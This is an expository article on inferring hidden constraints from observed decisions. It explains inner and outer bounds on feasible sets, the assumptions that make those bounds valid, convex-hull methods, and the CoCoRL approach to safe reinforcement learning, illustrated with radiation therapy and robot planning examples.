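# Inner and Outer Bounds on Feasible Sets Inferred from Decisions

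## Hidden constraints and the two bounds on a feasible set

Constraint inference uses observed decisions to work out which options a decision maker's unseen limits allow. The decision maker may be a person, a firm or a robot. An option that the decision maker chose must satisfy the limits, and an option that would have served the decision maker better but was not chosen presumably violates one of them. Many other options fit neither description, and the decisions alone are not enough to determine whether they are feasible. Some methods therefore compute an inner region, in which every option must be feasible, and an outer region, outside which no option can be feasible.

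In radiation therapy, for example, a planner designs the beams for a cancer patient, aiming for a high dose to the tumor and a low dose to the healthy organs around it. An oncologist then accepts the plan or sends it back with instructions on what to adjust. Written dose guidelines exist, but Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi (2022), in *Learning Acceptability Criteria from Good and Bad Decisions*, found that most accepted plans miss at least one of them, typically because the dose targets conflict or a limit is too strict for the patient. An oncologist may also reject a plan that meets every guideline, believing that a better one is achievable. The planner sees the oncologist's decisions but not the criteria behind them.

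### The forward problem and its inverse

To reason about such a decision maker, researchers assume that he or she solves an optimization problem. This *forward problem* is to minimize a cost over a *feasible set*, which contains all options that satisfy the decision maker's true constraints. In the linear version that Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020), in *Inferring Linear Feasible Regions using Inverse Optimization*, study, it reads:

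minimize c·x subject to Gx ≥ h and Ax ≥ b

Here x is a list of numbers that describes an option, such as the doses in a treatment plan. The observer knows the cost vector c and the constraints Gx ≥ h, which might be physical limits or published rules. The observer doesn't know the matrix A or the vector b, and tries to recover the region they define.

Inferring a feasible set from decisions is a branch of inverse optimization. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes the field as ordinary optimization in reverse, which takes decisions as input and looks for an objective, constraints or both that make those decisions exactly or approximately optimal. Most work infers the objective and takes the constraints as known. Inferring constraints is difficult in a different way because tailored constraints can make any decision optimal, as Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi point out. In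 the extreme case, the feasible set contains only the observed decision, so it explains that decision perfectly but is useless for judging any other option.

Robotics researchers study the same problem using different terms. Their options are states of a robot, and they call the feasible set the safe set and its complement the unsafe set. The observed decisions are demonstrations, which are trajectories that an expert produced while respecting constraints that were not given to the robot.

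### Version space, inner set and outer set

Suppose the observer has chosen a class of candidate constraints, such as all rectangular boxes. A parameter θ identifies each candidate, and S(θ) is its feasible set. The observer rules out every candidate that excludes an option the decision maker took or admits one that would have been better than an observed optimum. The remaining candidates, which all agree with the data, form the *version space* V. The term comes from machine learning; *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses it for the collection of unsafe sets that fit what a robot has observed.

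Two sets follow from V:

- The *inner set* I is the intersection of S(θ) over all θ in V.
- The *outer set* O is the union of S(θ) over all θ in V.

The *undecided region* is the part of O that lies outside I. Every option then falls under exactly one of three labels.

| Label | Candidates in V that admit the option | Position | Usual term in robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly feasible | All | Inside I | Guaranteed safe |
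| Undecided | Some but not all | Inside O, outside I | Unsure |
| Certainly infeasible | None | Outside O | Guaranteed unsafe |

V is often infinite, so a solver can't check its members one by one. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) uses two searches instead. The solver first looks for a constraint that fits the data and makes the option infeasible. If none exists, the option is certainly feasible. The solver also looks for a constraint that fits the data and makes the option feasible. If none exists, the option is certainly infeasible. When both searches succeed, the option is feasible under one constraint that fits the data and infeasible under another, so no method could settle its status from the same data and assumptions.

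The word "certainly" rests on one condition: the true constraint, θ*, must be in V. Given that, the proof is short. An option in I belongs to S(θ) for every θ in V, and θ* is one of these, so the option belongs to S(θ*). An option in S(θ*) belongs to at least one of the sets whose union is O, so it belongs to O. Therefore:

I ⊆ S(θ*) ⊆ O

In practice, the hard part is justifying the condition. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) derives it from two assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the exact form of the constraint and lacks only its parameters. The second is that each demonstration is locally optimal and therefore satisfies the KKT conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a local optimum of a constrained problem. The true parameters then pass every test derived from the data.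 Chou and colleagues say that a guarantee is difficult for suboptimal demonstrations, although in their experiments the estimates still tended to stay on the correct side.

Removing candidates from V can only enlarge I and shrink O, so new data never widen the undecided region as long as the assumptions hold. Adding candidates has the opposite effect. When the exact conditions are too hard for a solver, the observer can therefore relax them, work with a collection larger than V, and accept looser bounds that remain valid.

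The labels apply to options one at a time, and the outer set as a whole need not be a possible feasible set. In a small experiment from the 2018 work by Chou and colleagues, a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid by the shortest path that avoids a U-shaped obstacle. Each cell could be safe or unsafe, so the version space starts with 2²⁵ candidates, about 34 million. Marking the cells on four demonstrated paths as safe leaves 256. Each path shorter than a demonstration must also cross at least one unsafe cell, since otherwise the robot would have taken it. This leaves three candidates, which differ only in two cells. Every informative shorter path that crosses one of these cells also crosses the other, so at least one is unsafe, but no further demonstration can determine which. Both cells are undecided and lie in the outer set, yet no remaining candidate makes both safe. A planner that treated the outer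 set as the safe set could therefore approve a route through both cells.

### Inner approximations of the unsafe set

Terminology in the robotics literature can be confusing. Chou and colleagues (2020), for example, refer to "inner approximations" of both the safe set and the unsafe set. The inner approximation of the safe set is I. The inner approximation of the unsafe set contains the states that are unsafe under every θ in V, so its complement contains the states that are safe under at least one θ in V, which is O. A guaranteed underapproximation of the unsafe set therefore gives an outer bound on the safe set.

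"Conservative" is ambiguous in the same way, because these papers apply it to both estimates. A conservative estimate of the safe set leaves out some safe states, so a robot has less freedom to move. A conservative estimate of the unsafe set leaves out some unsafe states, so a robot that avoids only the states in the estimate can still hit an obstacle. Chou and colleagues therefore treat the second estimate as a fallback that lets a planner confirm a route is not definitely unsafe when the guaranteed-safe region is too small to contain one. In the stricter sense, a conservative estimate errs only toward calling a feasible option infeasible, which is true of the inner set but not the outer set.

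### An example with five decisions

A two-variable example adapted from Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh illustrates the definitions. A decision maker chooses two quantities, x₁ and x₂, to maximize their sum.

- **Observed decisions:** (2, 2), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (1.5, 1.5)
- **Known constraints:** x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0
- **Hidden constraints:** x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2

The true feasible set is a square with sides of length 2, minus the corner below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. Its area is 3.5. The five points, the objective and the first known constraint come from the original. This version adds the nonnegativity conditions to keep all areas finite, and the hidden constraints so that estimates can be checked against a known true set.

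Only (2, 2), with a sum of 4, counts as optimal. The other four decisions have smaller sums, and the observer uses them only to show that they are feasible. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, consider this a limitation of the approach. In their setting, every decision is optimal, up to noise, for the conditions under which the decision maker made it.

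Let the candidates be all regions that a finite number of linear inequalities can describe. Four options that nobody has observed show how the labels work:

- **(1.5, 1) is certainly feasible.** It lies halfway between (1, 1) and (2, 1), and a linear inequality that holds at two points also holds at their midpoint.
- **(3, 2) is certainly infeasible.** Its sum is 5, so if it were feasible, (2, 2) would not be optimal.
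- **(3, 0.5) is undecided.** The limits x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 2 explain all five decisions and exclude it. The single limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 explains them equally well and admits it.
- **(0.5, 1) is undecided.** The true constraints admit it, but a smaller square, with both quantities between 1 and 2, also fits the data and excludes it.

The point (3, 0.5) is actually infeasible and (0.5, 1) is feasible, so an observer who declared the whole undecided region either feasible or infeasible would be wrong about one of them.

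### Why one fitted set is not enough

Many methods still return a single region. Ren and colleagues, for example, choose the parameters that minimize an average loss, and they prove that the loss on a decision is zero exactly when the decision is optimal under the learned constraints. If the data are noise-free and the class contains the true constraints, every member of the version space has zero loss. The loss then does not distinguish between them, and the region returned depends on some other feature of the method, such as a secondary preference or the point at which the solver happens to stop.

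Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh encountered this with the five decisions above, where two different regions reproduce the data perfectly. When they gave the solver no preference among regions, it returned four copies of the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, which define the largest region the data allow. When they asked for constraints that lie evenly and closely around the observations, it returned the smallest region possible, the square with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2).

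The two regions give different answers once the objective changes, and predicting the effect of such a change is one reason to infer constraints. Suppose the decision maker now wants to maximize x₁ alone. The optimum over the large region is (4, 0), where x₁ is twice its hidden limit, while the small square gives the correct maximum of 2. If the aim is instead to minimize x₁, the small square gives 1, although the true constraints permit 0.

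These errors are rarely equally serious. If a model wrongly calls a treatment plan acceptable, the plan needs another round of revision, provided that an oncologist still reviews it. A robot arm that moves through a region wrongly marked as safe may strike someone, whereas a region wrongly marked as unsafe means a detour. When wrongly calling something feasible is the more serious error, a user needs to know which parts of a fitted region follow from the data and which parts the method filled in.

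A single fitted function does not show whether the demonstrations determine a state's feasibility. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, train a neural network on safe demonstrations and on simulated trajectories that would have earned more reward, which they treat as evidence of infeasibility. In simulation, their robots behave more safely than robots trained with earlier methods that also learn from fixed data. This result concerns performance in the tested tasks. The network gives the same kind of output for a state far from any demonstration as for a state whose feasibility the demonstrations determine.

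*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) draws several plausible constraints from a statistical model because the data leave some uncertainty, and uses the draws to decide which demonstration to request next. The draws show disagreement among plausible constraints but do not bound it, since ten draws may all admit a state that an eleventh would exclude.

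The inner set does give a bound, but Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, warn that the guaranteed-safe region can be so small or disconnected that no route from start to goal stays inside it. For an arm in a cluttered home, for example, no trajectory is guaranteed safe unless the demonstrations activate every one of the many constraints. Their planner therefore enters the undecided region when necessary, and weighs the risk of a violation there against the cost of the route.

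## Choosing assumptions before computing any bound

The size of the undecided region depends on the analyst's assumptions as well as on the data. Five questions need an answer before any computation:

- Are the observed decisions truly feasible?
- Is the feasible set convex?
- Does the analyst know the cost?
- Are the decisions globally optimal, or only locally?
- What form does the constraint take?

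An analyst who assumes too little may get bounds too loose to use, but a false assumption may make the bounds wrong.

### Why stronger assumptions tighten the bounds

Every assumption removes candidates from the version space, so it tightens the bounds in the same way as new data. Chou and colleagues (2020) state the principle as a lemma. Let B and B′ be two collections of candidate constraints, with B contained in B′. Write I(B) for the options that every candidate in B admits, and O(B) for the options that at least one candidate in B admits. Then:

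I(B′) ⊆ I(B) and O(B) ⊆ O(B′)

B′ contains every candidate in B. So if every candidate in B′ admits an option, every candidate in B does too, and if some candidate in B admits an option, some candidate in B′ does too.

Dropping a true assumption loosens the bounds but leaves them valid. A false assumption may rule out the true constraint, in which case neither bound is guaranteed to hold. The results can still look better, because a false assumption also leaves fewer candidates and a smaller undecided region.

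### Feasible decisions

Suppose the analyst assumes only that the observed decisions are feasible, and nothing about the shape of the feasible set. In the two-variable example, a candidate can then be any set of points that contains the five decisions and satisfies the known constraints. The inner set is the smallest candidate, the five points alone, and the outer set is the largest, the unbounded region that the known constraints allow. These bounds don't determine whether (1.5, 1) is feasible, even though it lies halfway between two observed decisions.

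Without the assumption of feasibility, the five points drop out of the inner set too. The outer set also depends on this assumption, because (2, 2) can't be the optimum if it isn't feasible. Methods for noisy decisions weaken the assumption without dropping it entirely.

Part of this assumption is easy to check. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh require every observation to satisfy the known constraints, since otherwise the inverse problem has no solution. A violation may mean that someone recorded a decision incorrectly, or that a supposedly known constraint doesn't restrict the decision maker. Dose guidelines, for example, don't restrict the decision maker, so an analyst shouldn't enter them as hard constraints.

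### Convexity

A set is convex if every weighted average of two of its members also belongs to it. Assuming convexity enlarges the inner set from the observed points to their convex hull, which in the example is the square between 1 and 2. The assumption doesn't change the outer set here, because the region the known constraints allow is already convex and remains a candidate for the feasible set.

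If the feasible set is convex, computing an inner bound requires few other assumptions. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers drivers who follow the same safety rules but have different goals, such as turning left or right. Each demonstration is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), described by a list of its expected feature totals. Each safety constraint caps a weighted sum of these totals. If two policies satisfy the constraint, so does any policy whose totals are a weighted average of theirs. Every policy in the convex hull of the demonstrations is therefore safe, regardless of the drivers' goals or how well they pursued them.

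Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. For any policy outside the hull, some goals and constraints make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe. Lindner and colleagues need the demonstrations to be optimal only for a separate result, that the hull eventually contains a best policy for new tasks.

In their setting, convexity follows from how they define the constraints. It doesn't carry over to a robot's position, because two safe paths may pass an obstacle on opposite sides, and the average of the two runs through it.

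For other kinds of decisions, convexity needs its own justification. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) assumes a rational decision maker who implicitly solves a convex problem, and treats this assumption as unrestrictive. However, if a factory can run one machine or two, but not one and a half, its feasible set isn't convex. Rejected decisions can be used to test convexity. If one lies inside the convex hull of the accepted decisions, no convex set can contain all the accepted decisions and exclude it, so either the feasible set isn't convex or one of the labels is wrong.

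### A known cost

The outer set depends on the objective, because an analyst who doesn't know the objective can't tell which options would have been better. In the example, (3, 2) must be infeasible because its sum exceeds 4. Now suppose the objective could be any nonconstant linear function. If the decision maker wanted to maximize x₂, (3, 2) would be no better than (2, 2) and could be feasible. If the decision maker wanted to minimize x₁, (1, 1) would be one of the best decisions and even (3, 3) could be feasible. The outer set therefore again includes every option that the known constraints allow, while the inner set remains the same square.

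Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh assume a known objective for this reason. They argue that if the objective is unknown, the analyst finds a region that makes a decision optimal for some objective that happens to fit, and cannot judge how good the decision is.

Partial knowledge of the cost can be enough. Chou and colleagues (2020) tested this with demonstrations of a robot moving around a box-shaped obstacle in the plane. They compared two descriptions of what the robot might be minimizing:

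- **Two weights, each between −5 and 5.** The cost adds up the squared horizontal and vertical steps, each multiplied by its weight. If both weights are −1, the robot prefers long paths. Given its fixed start, goal and maximum step size, the observed paths are locally optimal for this cost even if no obstacle influenced them. An obstacle could then lie anywhere that the paths don't cross, or not exist at all. The method found no region that was certainly safe or certainly unsafe.
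- **Twenty weights, each between 0.001 and 5.** The cost adds up ten different even powers of the steps in each direction. Every permitted combination penalizes longer paths, so only an obstacle can explain the detours. The method recovered the safe and unsafe sets completely.

The range of behavior that the weights permit thus matters more than the number of weights. Many weights can be unknown as long as no combination of them explains the decisions without the hidden constraint. The experiment also shows that the cost can affect the inner set when the constraint has a fixed form. If the unsafe set is known to be a single box, locating the box also shows that everything outside it is safe.

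A cost model that predicts values well can still give poor results in methods based on KKT conditions, because these methods use the cost's gradient. The gradient describes how the cost responds to small changes in a decision. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to match its values. On one simulated running task, constraint violations rose from about 54 to about 134 steps per 1,000. When they also trained the network to match the true reward's gradient, violations fell to about 51. This fix requires the true gradient, so the experiment shows that a learned cost needs an accurate gradient but not how to learn one from behavior.

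### Global or local optimality

A decision is globally optimal if no feasible option is better, and locally optimal if no feasible option close to it is better. When the feasible set is convex and the cost is linear, as in the two-variable example, every locally optimal decision is also globally optimal. For a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side, a path on one side can be locally optimal even if a path on the other side is better.

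If a demonstration is globally optimal, every trajectory that obeys the known constraints and has a lower objective value must violate a hidden constraint. Chou and colleagues (2020) prove that assuming global optimality rules out at least as much as assuming local optimality. A globally optimal demonstration is also locally optimal, so it satisfies the KKT conditions, and global optimality imposes further conditions. The version space is therefore no larger, and the result follows from the lemma.

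In their illustration, two paths bend around a box. If we assume the paths are globally optimal, the obstacle must block the shortcuts. Any box that contains the blocked points also contains the area between them, so that area is certainly unsafe. If we assume only that the paths are locally optimal, a horizontal line with no thickness could explain both, since it touches each path at its midpoint and prevents any small improvement. No area is then certainly unsafe.

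The theorem assumes that the analyst has all the trajectories with lower objective values, but in practice a program can only sample some of them. In tests with a robot arm and a quadrotor, the method based on local optimality learned more than an earlier method that sampled them.

Wrongly assuming global optimality can lead an analyst to rule out feasible options with false certainty. Suppose a person guides a robot to the left of a table, although the route on the right is shorter and equally safe. An analyst who assumes global optimality concludes that some point on the right-hand route is infeasible. This conclusion removes the true constraint, which allows the whole route, from the version space, so the outer set may exclude feasible options. Assuming only local optimality avoids this error because it compares the path only with nearby paths. The same risk applies to Zhang and colleagues'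 proof that a simulated trajectory with more reward than the expert's must violate a constraint. The proof requires a globally optimal expert, a condition they don't expect to hold exactly in practice.

A compromise is to assume that decisions are within a known margin of optimal. Chou and colleagues (2019) allow a demonstration's cost to be up to 1 + δ times the global optimum, and count a trajectory as unsafe only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. In the two-variable example, if (2, 2) achieves at least 90 percent of the best possible sum, that sum is at most 4/0.9, or about 4.44, and the outer set expands accordingly.

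The margin is itself an assumption. In an experiment with human demonstrations in virtual reality, Chou and colleagues used only trajectories whose cost was less than 0.9 times that of the demonstration. With few demonstrations, the method still marked some safe orientations of a robot arm as unsafe. They attribute this error partly to imperfect knowledge of the margin.

Decisions may also fail to be locally optimal, which an analyst can check using the KKT conditions. In two tasks, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover a limit of −3 on how far back a simulated robot could move. They obtained −2.98 in one task but −2.05 in the other, where the demonstrations violated the KKT conditions more. An analyst who drops the optimality assumption altogether has only the known constraints as an outer set, but can still use a convex hull of feasible decisions as an inner set.

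### The form of the constraint

A model can fit the data perfectly even when its assumption about form is false, so the error can go unnoticed. In the two-variable example, suppose the analyst believes that the only hidden limit is a single linear inequality. Only x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 fits, because any other inequality that allows (2, 2) would also allow a better option. With one candidate left, the inner and outer sets coincide. The analyst would then call (3, 0.5) certainly feasible, although the true limit x₁ ≤ 2 excludes it. The true set was never among the candidates because it has two hidden limits.

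Chou and colleagues (2019) give a similar counterexample for obstacles. Suppose the unsafe set consists of two boxes but the model allows only one, and the data imply that a point in each box is unsafe. Any single box that contains both points also contains the rectangle between them, so the method labels safe space in that rectangle as guaranteed unsafe.

When the constraint's form is unknown, their method builds the unsafe set as a union of simple sets. It starts with one box and adds another whenever no arrangement of the current boxes fits the data. The final count is the smallest number of boxes that can fit the data, so the true constraint needs at least that many.

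If the model has at least as many boxes as the true constraint needs, both bounds are valid. The surplus boxes can be empty, so the true constraint is still a candidate, and by the lemma the extra boxes can only loosen the bounds. If the model has too few boxes, neither bound is guaranteed, but each recovered box still overlaps the true unsafe set, because otherwise one fewer box would have been enough to fit the data.

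The data can't provide an upper limit on the number of boxes, because part of the constraint may never have influenced an observed path. An analyst with outside knowledge can set a high limit and accept smaller guaranteed regions. Otherwise, the analyst must rely on demonstrations that cover the space well, and the guarantee holds only asymptotically.

In one of their experiments, a U-shaped obstacle required three boxes, but after two demonstrations two boxes were enough to fit the data, and the "guaranteed" unsafe region included safe space. The third demonstration forced the method to add a box, which removed the error but reduced how much of the obstacle the region covered. In another experiment, the obstacle was a diagonal "I", which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly. The method needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes with one, two, three and four demonstrations, so the count can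 stop rising even when the model isn't complex enough.

Analysts can also avoid choosing a form for the constraint. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the KKT conditions to find where demonstrations touch the constraint and which way its boundary faces there, neither of which depends on a particular form. The method then fits a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to possible functions. A planner can use this model to satisfy the constraint with a chosen probability, but it can no longer treat any state as certainly safe or unsafe. The probability is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how smoothly the constraint varies.

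### Signs that an assumption is false

An empty version space is the clearest warning that an assumption is wrong, although it doesn't identify which one. Other symptoms are more specific. Some methods hide an empty version space. When no constraint fits, Chou and colleagues (2019) let the solver disregard as few of the supposedly unsafe trajectories as possible. An analyst who uses this option should check how many it disregarded.

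| Assumption | Bound affected | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are feasible | Inner; also outer if the supposed optimum is infeasible | An observed decision violates a known constraint |
| Feasible set is convex | Inner | A rejected option lies inside the convex hull of accepted ones |
| Cost is known | Outer; also inner for some constraint forms | Decisions depart from the predicted optimum even where no constraint is near |
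| Decisions are globally optimal | Outer; also inner for some constraint forms | A cheaper option turns out to be feasible |
| Decisions are locally optimal | Outer; also inner for some constraint forms | Demonstrations miss the KKT conditions by a wide margin |
| Constraint has the assumed form | Both | New data force a more complex model, and "guaranteed" regions shrink |

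## Building the inner set from accepted decisions

When the feasible set is convex, the inner set is the convex hull of the accepted decisions. The observer can compute it without knowing the decision maker's objective or the number of hidden constraints.

### Why the inner set is exactly the hull

Call the accepted decisions d₁, …, dₖ. An option q lies in their hull if there are weights λ₁, …, λₖ, none of them negative, that sum to one and satisfy q = λ₁d₁ + … + λₖdₖ. Suppose one hidden constraint is a·x ≥ b. Every accepted decision satisfies it, so:

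a·q = λ₁(a·d₁) + … + λₖ(a·dₖ) ≥ (λ₁ + … + λₖ)b = b

The same calculation works for every other linear constraint. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh use this to prove that any system of linear constraints that fits the observations also allows every point in their convex hull.

The inner set can't be larger, because the hull is itself a possible feasible set. It is convex, it contains every accepted decision, and a finite number of linear inequalities describe it. If these inequalities were the decision maker's true limits, the observer would see the same data, and everything outside the hull would be infeasible. This holds even if the observer knows the objective and it is linear, because a linear objective reaches its best value over a hull at one of the points that generate it, so the best observed decision remains optimal.

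In the two-variable example, the square between 1 and 2 has an area of 1, so it covers about 29 percent of the true feasible set. The decision (1.5, 1.5) lies inside the square and adds nothing. The feasible options outside the square all have a value below 1 for at least one quantity, and someone who maximizes the sum has little reason to choose them. If the observer also saw the decision (0, 1), the hull's area would grow to 1.5, and (0.5, 1) would change from undecided to certainly feasible. The observer would need to see a decision at each of the true set's five corners to recover all of it.

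Knowing the form of the constraint can replace many observations. Chou and colleagues point out that if the hidden limits form a box with sides parallel to the axes, the smallest such box around any known safe points is also safe. The decisions (1, 1) and (2, 2) then show that the whole square between them is safe, whereas their hull is only the line segment joining them. The advantage grows with dimension. A hull recovers a six-dimensional box only if the data include all 64 corners, but two opposite corners are enough to determine the box when its form is known. In one simulated task, Chou and colleagues recovered a six-dimensional box of safe positions and orientations for a robot arm's end effector from seven demonstrations.

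### Testing whether an option is in the hull

The definition of the hull is already a test that a computer can run. Given an option q, a solver looks for weights that satisfy three conditions:

- λ₁d₁ + … + λₖdₖ = q
- λ₁ + … + λₖ = 1
- λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

This is a linear program with one unknown per accepted decision, and solvers can handle many thousands of unknowns. For q = (1.25, 1.5), one solution gives weight 0.5 to (1.5, 1.5) and 0.25 each to (1, 1) and (1, 2). The weights needn't be unique, since any valid set proves that q is feasible.

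If no weights exist, there is a linear inequality that every accepted decision satisfies and q violates. For q = (0.5, 1), one such inequality is x₁ ≥ 1. This inequality doesn't show that q is infeasible, but it gives the observer a specific limit to ask the decision maker about. If the decision maker denies having that limit, the observer learns something that wasn't in the data.

The alternative is to compute the hull's facets, the flat pieces of its boundary, and write one inequality for each. The square has four: x₁ ≥ 1, x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≤ 2. Once the facets are known, testing an option takes only arithmetic, and a person can read the limits directly. But for k points in n dimensions, the number of facets can grow as fast as k raised to the power n/2 (with n/2 rounded down). By a bound that Peter McMullen proved in 1970, the hull of 100 points in ten dimensions can have up to about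 61 million facets, while the membership program for the same points has 100 weights and 11 equations.

A planner can also put the weights into a larger optimization problem and search for the best option in the hull without computing any facets. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno et al., 2021) does this with 121,589 simulated food baskets, each a list of 25 ingredient amounts. Using this many weights slows the solver, so for convex problems the method starts with a few data points and adds others only while they improve the solution. The running time then hardly depends on the size of the dataset.

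If the objective is linear and the planner adds no other constraints, searching the hull can't find an option better than the best accepted decision. The hull is more useful when the objective is nonlinear or the planner adds constraints. Suppose the decision maker in the example wants to maximize x₁, and a new rule limits x₁ + x₂ to 2.5. The best option in the hull is (1.5, 1), which nobody has chosen before. The true constraints would allow x₁ = 2, so staying in the hull to guarantee feasibility gives up a quarter of the achievable value.

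### Safe policies from demonstrators with different goals

A decision maker with one fixed goal tends to return to the same part of the feasible set. Decisions by people with different goals are more spread out, so their hull is larger. Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), which Lindner and colleagues apply to drivers with different goals, takes advantage of this.

The setting is a constrained Markov decision process. An agent moves through a sequence of states. At each step t it is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, which together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each step earns a reward and may incur several kinds of cost. The agent seeks a policy π that maximizes the expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each cost below a threshold:

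Jⱼ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ξⱼ for every cost j

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The observer knows neither the costs cⱼ nor the thresholds ξⱼ.

The observer has a list of features f(s, a) that describe each step, such as whether the car is speeding. A policy's feature expectations are the expected discounted totals of these features, f(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ)]. Lindner and colleagues assume that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights φⱼ. The policy's expected discounted total of cost j is then Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ·f(π), so each safety limit is a linear inequality in the feature expectations, and the hull argument applies to policies just as it does to treatment plans or quantities. If there are finitely many states and actions, the weighted-sum assumption loses no generality, because the observer can use a separate feature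 for each state-action pair.

An agent can achieve a weighted average of two policies' feature expectations by flipping a weighted coin before setting out, then following the first policy for the whole trip if it lands heads and the second if it lands tails. This mixture is therefore safe if both policies are. Any other policy with the same feature expectations has the same expected costs and is equally safe.

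"Safe" refers to these expected totals and doesn't rule out accidents. In the driving experiment, one limit allows collisions in up to 5 percent of time steps.

To use the hull, Lindner and colleagues compute its facets. Each facet is an inequality on the feature expectations, so it defines a cost function and a threshold. Together these form a constrained problem that standard reinforcement learning software can solve for any new reward. The number of inferred constraints may differ from the number of true ones.

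The same construction shows why no policy outside the hull is guaranteed to be safe. The inferred problem could be the true one, because every demonstration would be optimal in it if the reward were constant.

### Why inferring a reward is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) explains behavior by inferring a reward that would make it optimal. Lindner and colleagues use a small example to show why this can fail when behavior is subject to limits. The example has one state and two actions, and a safe policy may take each action at most half the time. The only safe policy therefore picks each action with equal probability. A reward makes this policy optimal only if it is the same for both actions, but then always taking the first action is also optimal, even though it exceeds the limit on that action.

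A penalty shared by all demonstrators doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one demonstrator values both actions equally, and another gets one more unit of reward from the second action. The limits force both to randomize evenly. A penalty that leaves the first demonstrator indifferent between the actions can't also leave the second indifferent, so no single penalty reproduces both policies. CoCoRL avoids this because it doesn't model why the demonstrators acted as they did. The two demonstrations have identical feature expectations, so the hull is a single point.

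### Experiments with CoCoRL

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with four alternatives:

- **Average IRL** infers a reward for each demonstration and adds their average to the reward for the new task.
- **Shared Reward IRL** splits each inferred reward into an individual part and a penalty that all demonstrations share.
- **Known Reward IRL** receives the true rewards and infers only the shared penalty.
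- **Idealized imitation** keeps exact copies of the demonstrated policies and picks the one that earns the most on the new task.

The first tests used 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells, where four constraints restricted how often the agent could visit the limited cells. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, which approached the best safe policy with more demonstrations. The IRL methods violated the constraints, although in a supplementary comparison the policies from Average IRL and Shared Reward IRL became safe with more demonstrations but earned less reward than the best safe policy.

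Imitation matched CoCoRL exactly on the original task and when the goals moved. This follows from the geometry, since a linear reward is highest at one of the demonstrated policies. They differed when the environment changed so that the agent, which had moved at random 20 percent of the time in training, never did so in testing. A copied policy then visits cells at different rates and may exceed a limit. CoCoRL's inferred limits apply to the totals, so a solver can look for a policy that meets them under the new conditions.

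The second set of tests used simulated cars at a four-way intersection. The true constraints limited how often a car could speed (20 percent of time steps), drive too close to another car (20 percent), leave the road (10 percent) and collide (5 percent). Whenever the solver found a policy in the hull, that policy satisfied these constraints. Sometimes the solver found none, especially when the hull was small. The car then used a default policy of standing still before the intersection, which received no reward. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to achieve high rewards.

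IRL earned reasonable rewards and usually avoided crashes, but it violated constraints that conflicted with the reward, such as speed limits. It violated constraints much more often on a new task, probably because the learned penalty was the wrong size for the new reward. Imitation did better than CoCoRL on the original task, partly because it copied the demonstrated behavior perfectly and needed no policy search. Imitation did much worse when the demonstrations contained only left and right turns and the test required going straight, and it became unsafe when the surrounding drivers were more aggressive than in training.

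CoCoRL's success at going straight depended on which features the researchers gave it. The simulator had nine, including one for each direction, but CoCoRL received only the four that describe bad events. With all nine, every demonstration would have a total of zero for going straight, and so would every policy in the hull, which would put going straight outside the inner set. Leaving out the direction features assumes that direction doesn't affect safety. This was true in the simulator, where the researchers had written the constraints themselves. In real traffic, an observer who leaves out a feature that affects safety loses the guarantee.

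The demonstrations were also synthetic and obeyed the true constraints by design. If the observer estimates feature expectations from a limited number of trips, policies in the estimated hull may slightly exceed a limit.

### Flat hulls and high dimensions

The convex hull of k points has at most k − 1 dimensions. Two decisions give a line segment and three give at most a triangle, no matter how many variables each decision has. The three decisions (1, 1), (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) lie on one line, so they give only a segment, and every option just beside that segment remains undecided.

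Flat hulls also need extra steps in software, because the program that Lindner and colleagues use to compute facets requires a hull with volume. They first project the demonstrations onto the smaller space that the demonstrations span, compute the hull there, and translate the inequalities back, adding conditions that keep the policy in that space. In practice, they let a policy deviate from the space by a small tolerance, which makes it easier to find a feasible policy. However, policies that deviate lie slightly outside the hull, so the safety theorem no longer covers them exactly.

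They also leave out demonstrations that add little. Starting from one demonstration, the program repeatedly adds whichever is farthest from the current hull, and stops when the farthest remaining one is close enough. This reduces the number of facets and can't cause a false guarantee, because leaving out points only shrinks the hull.

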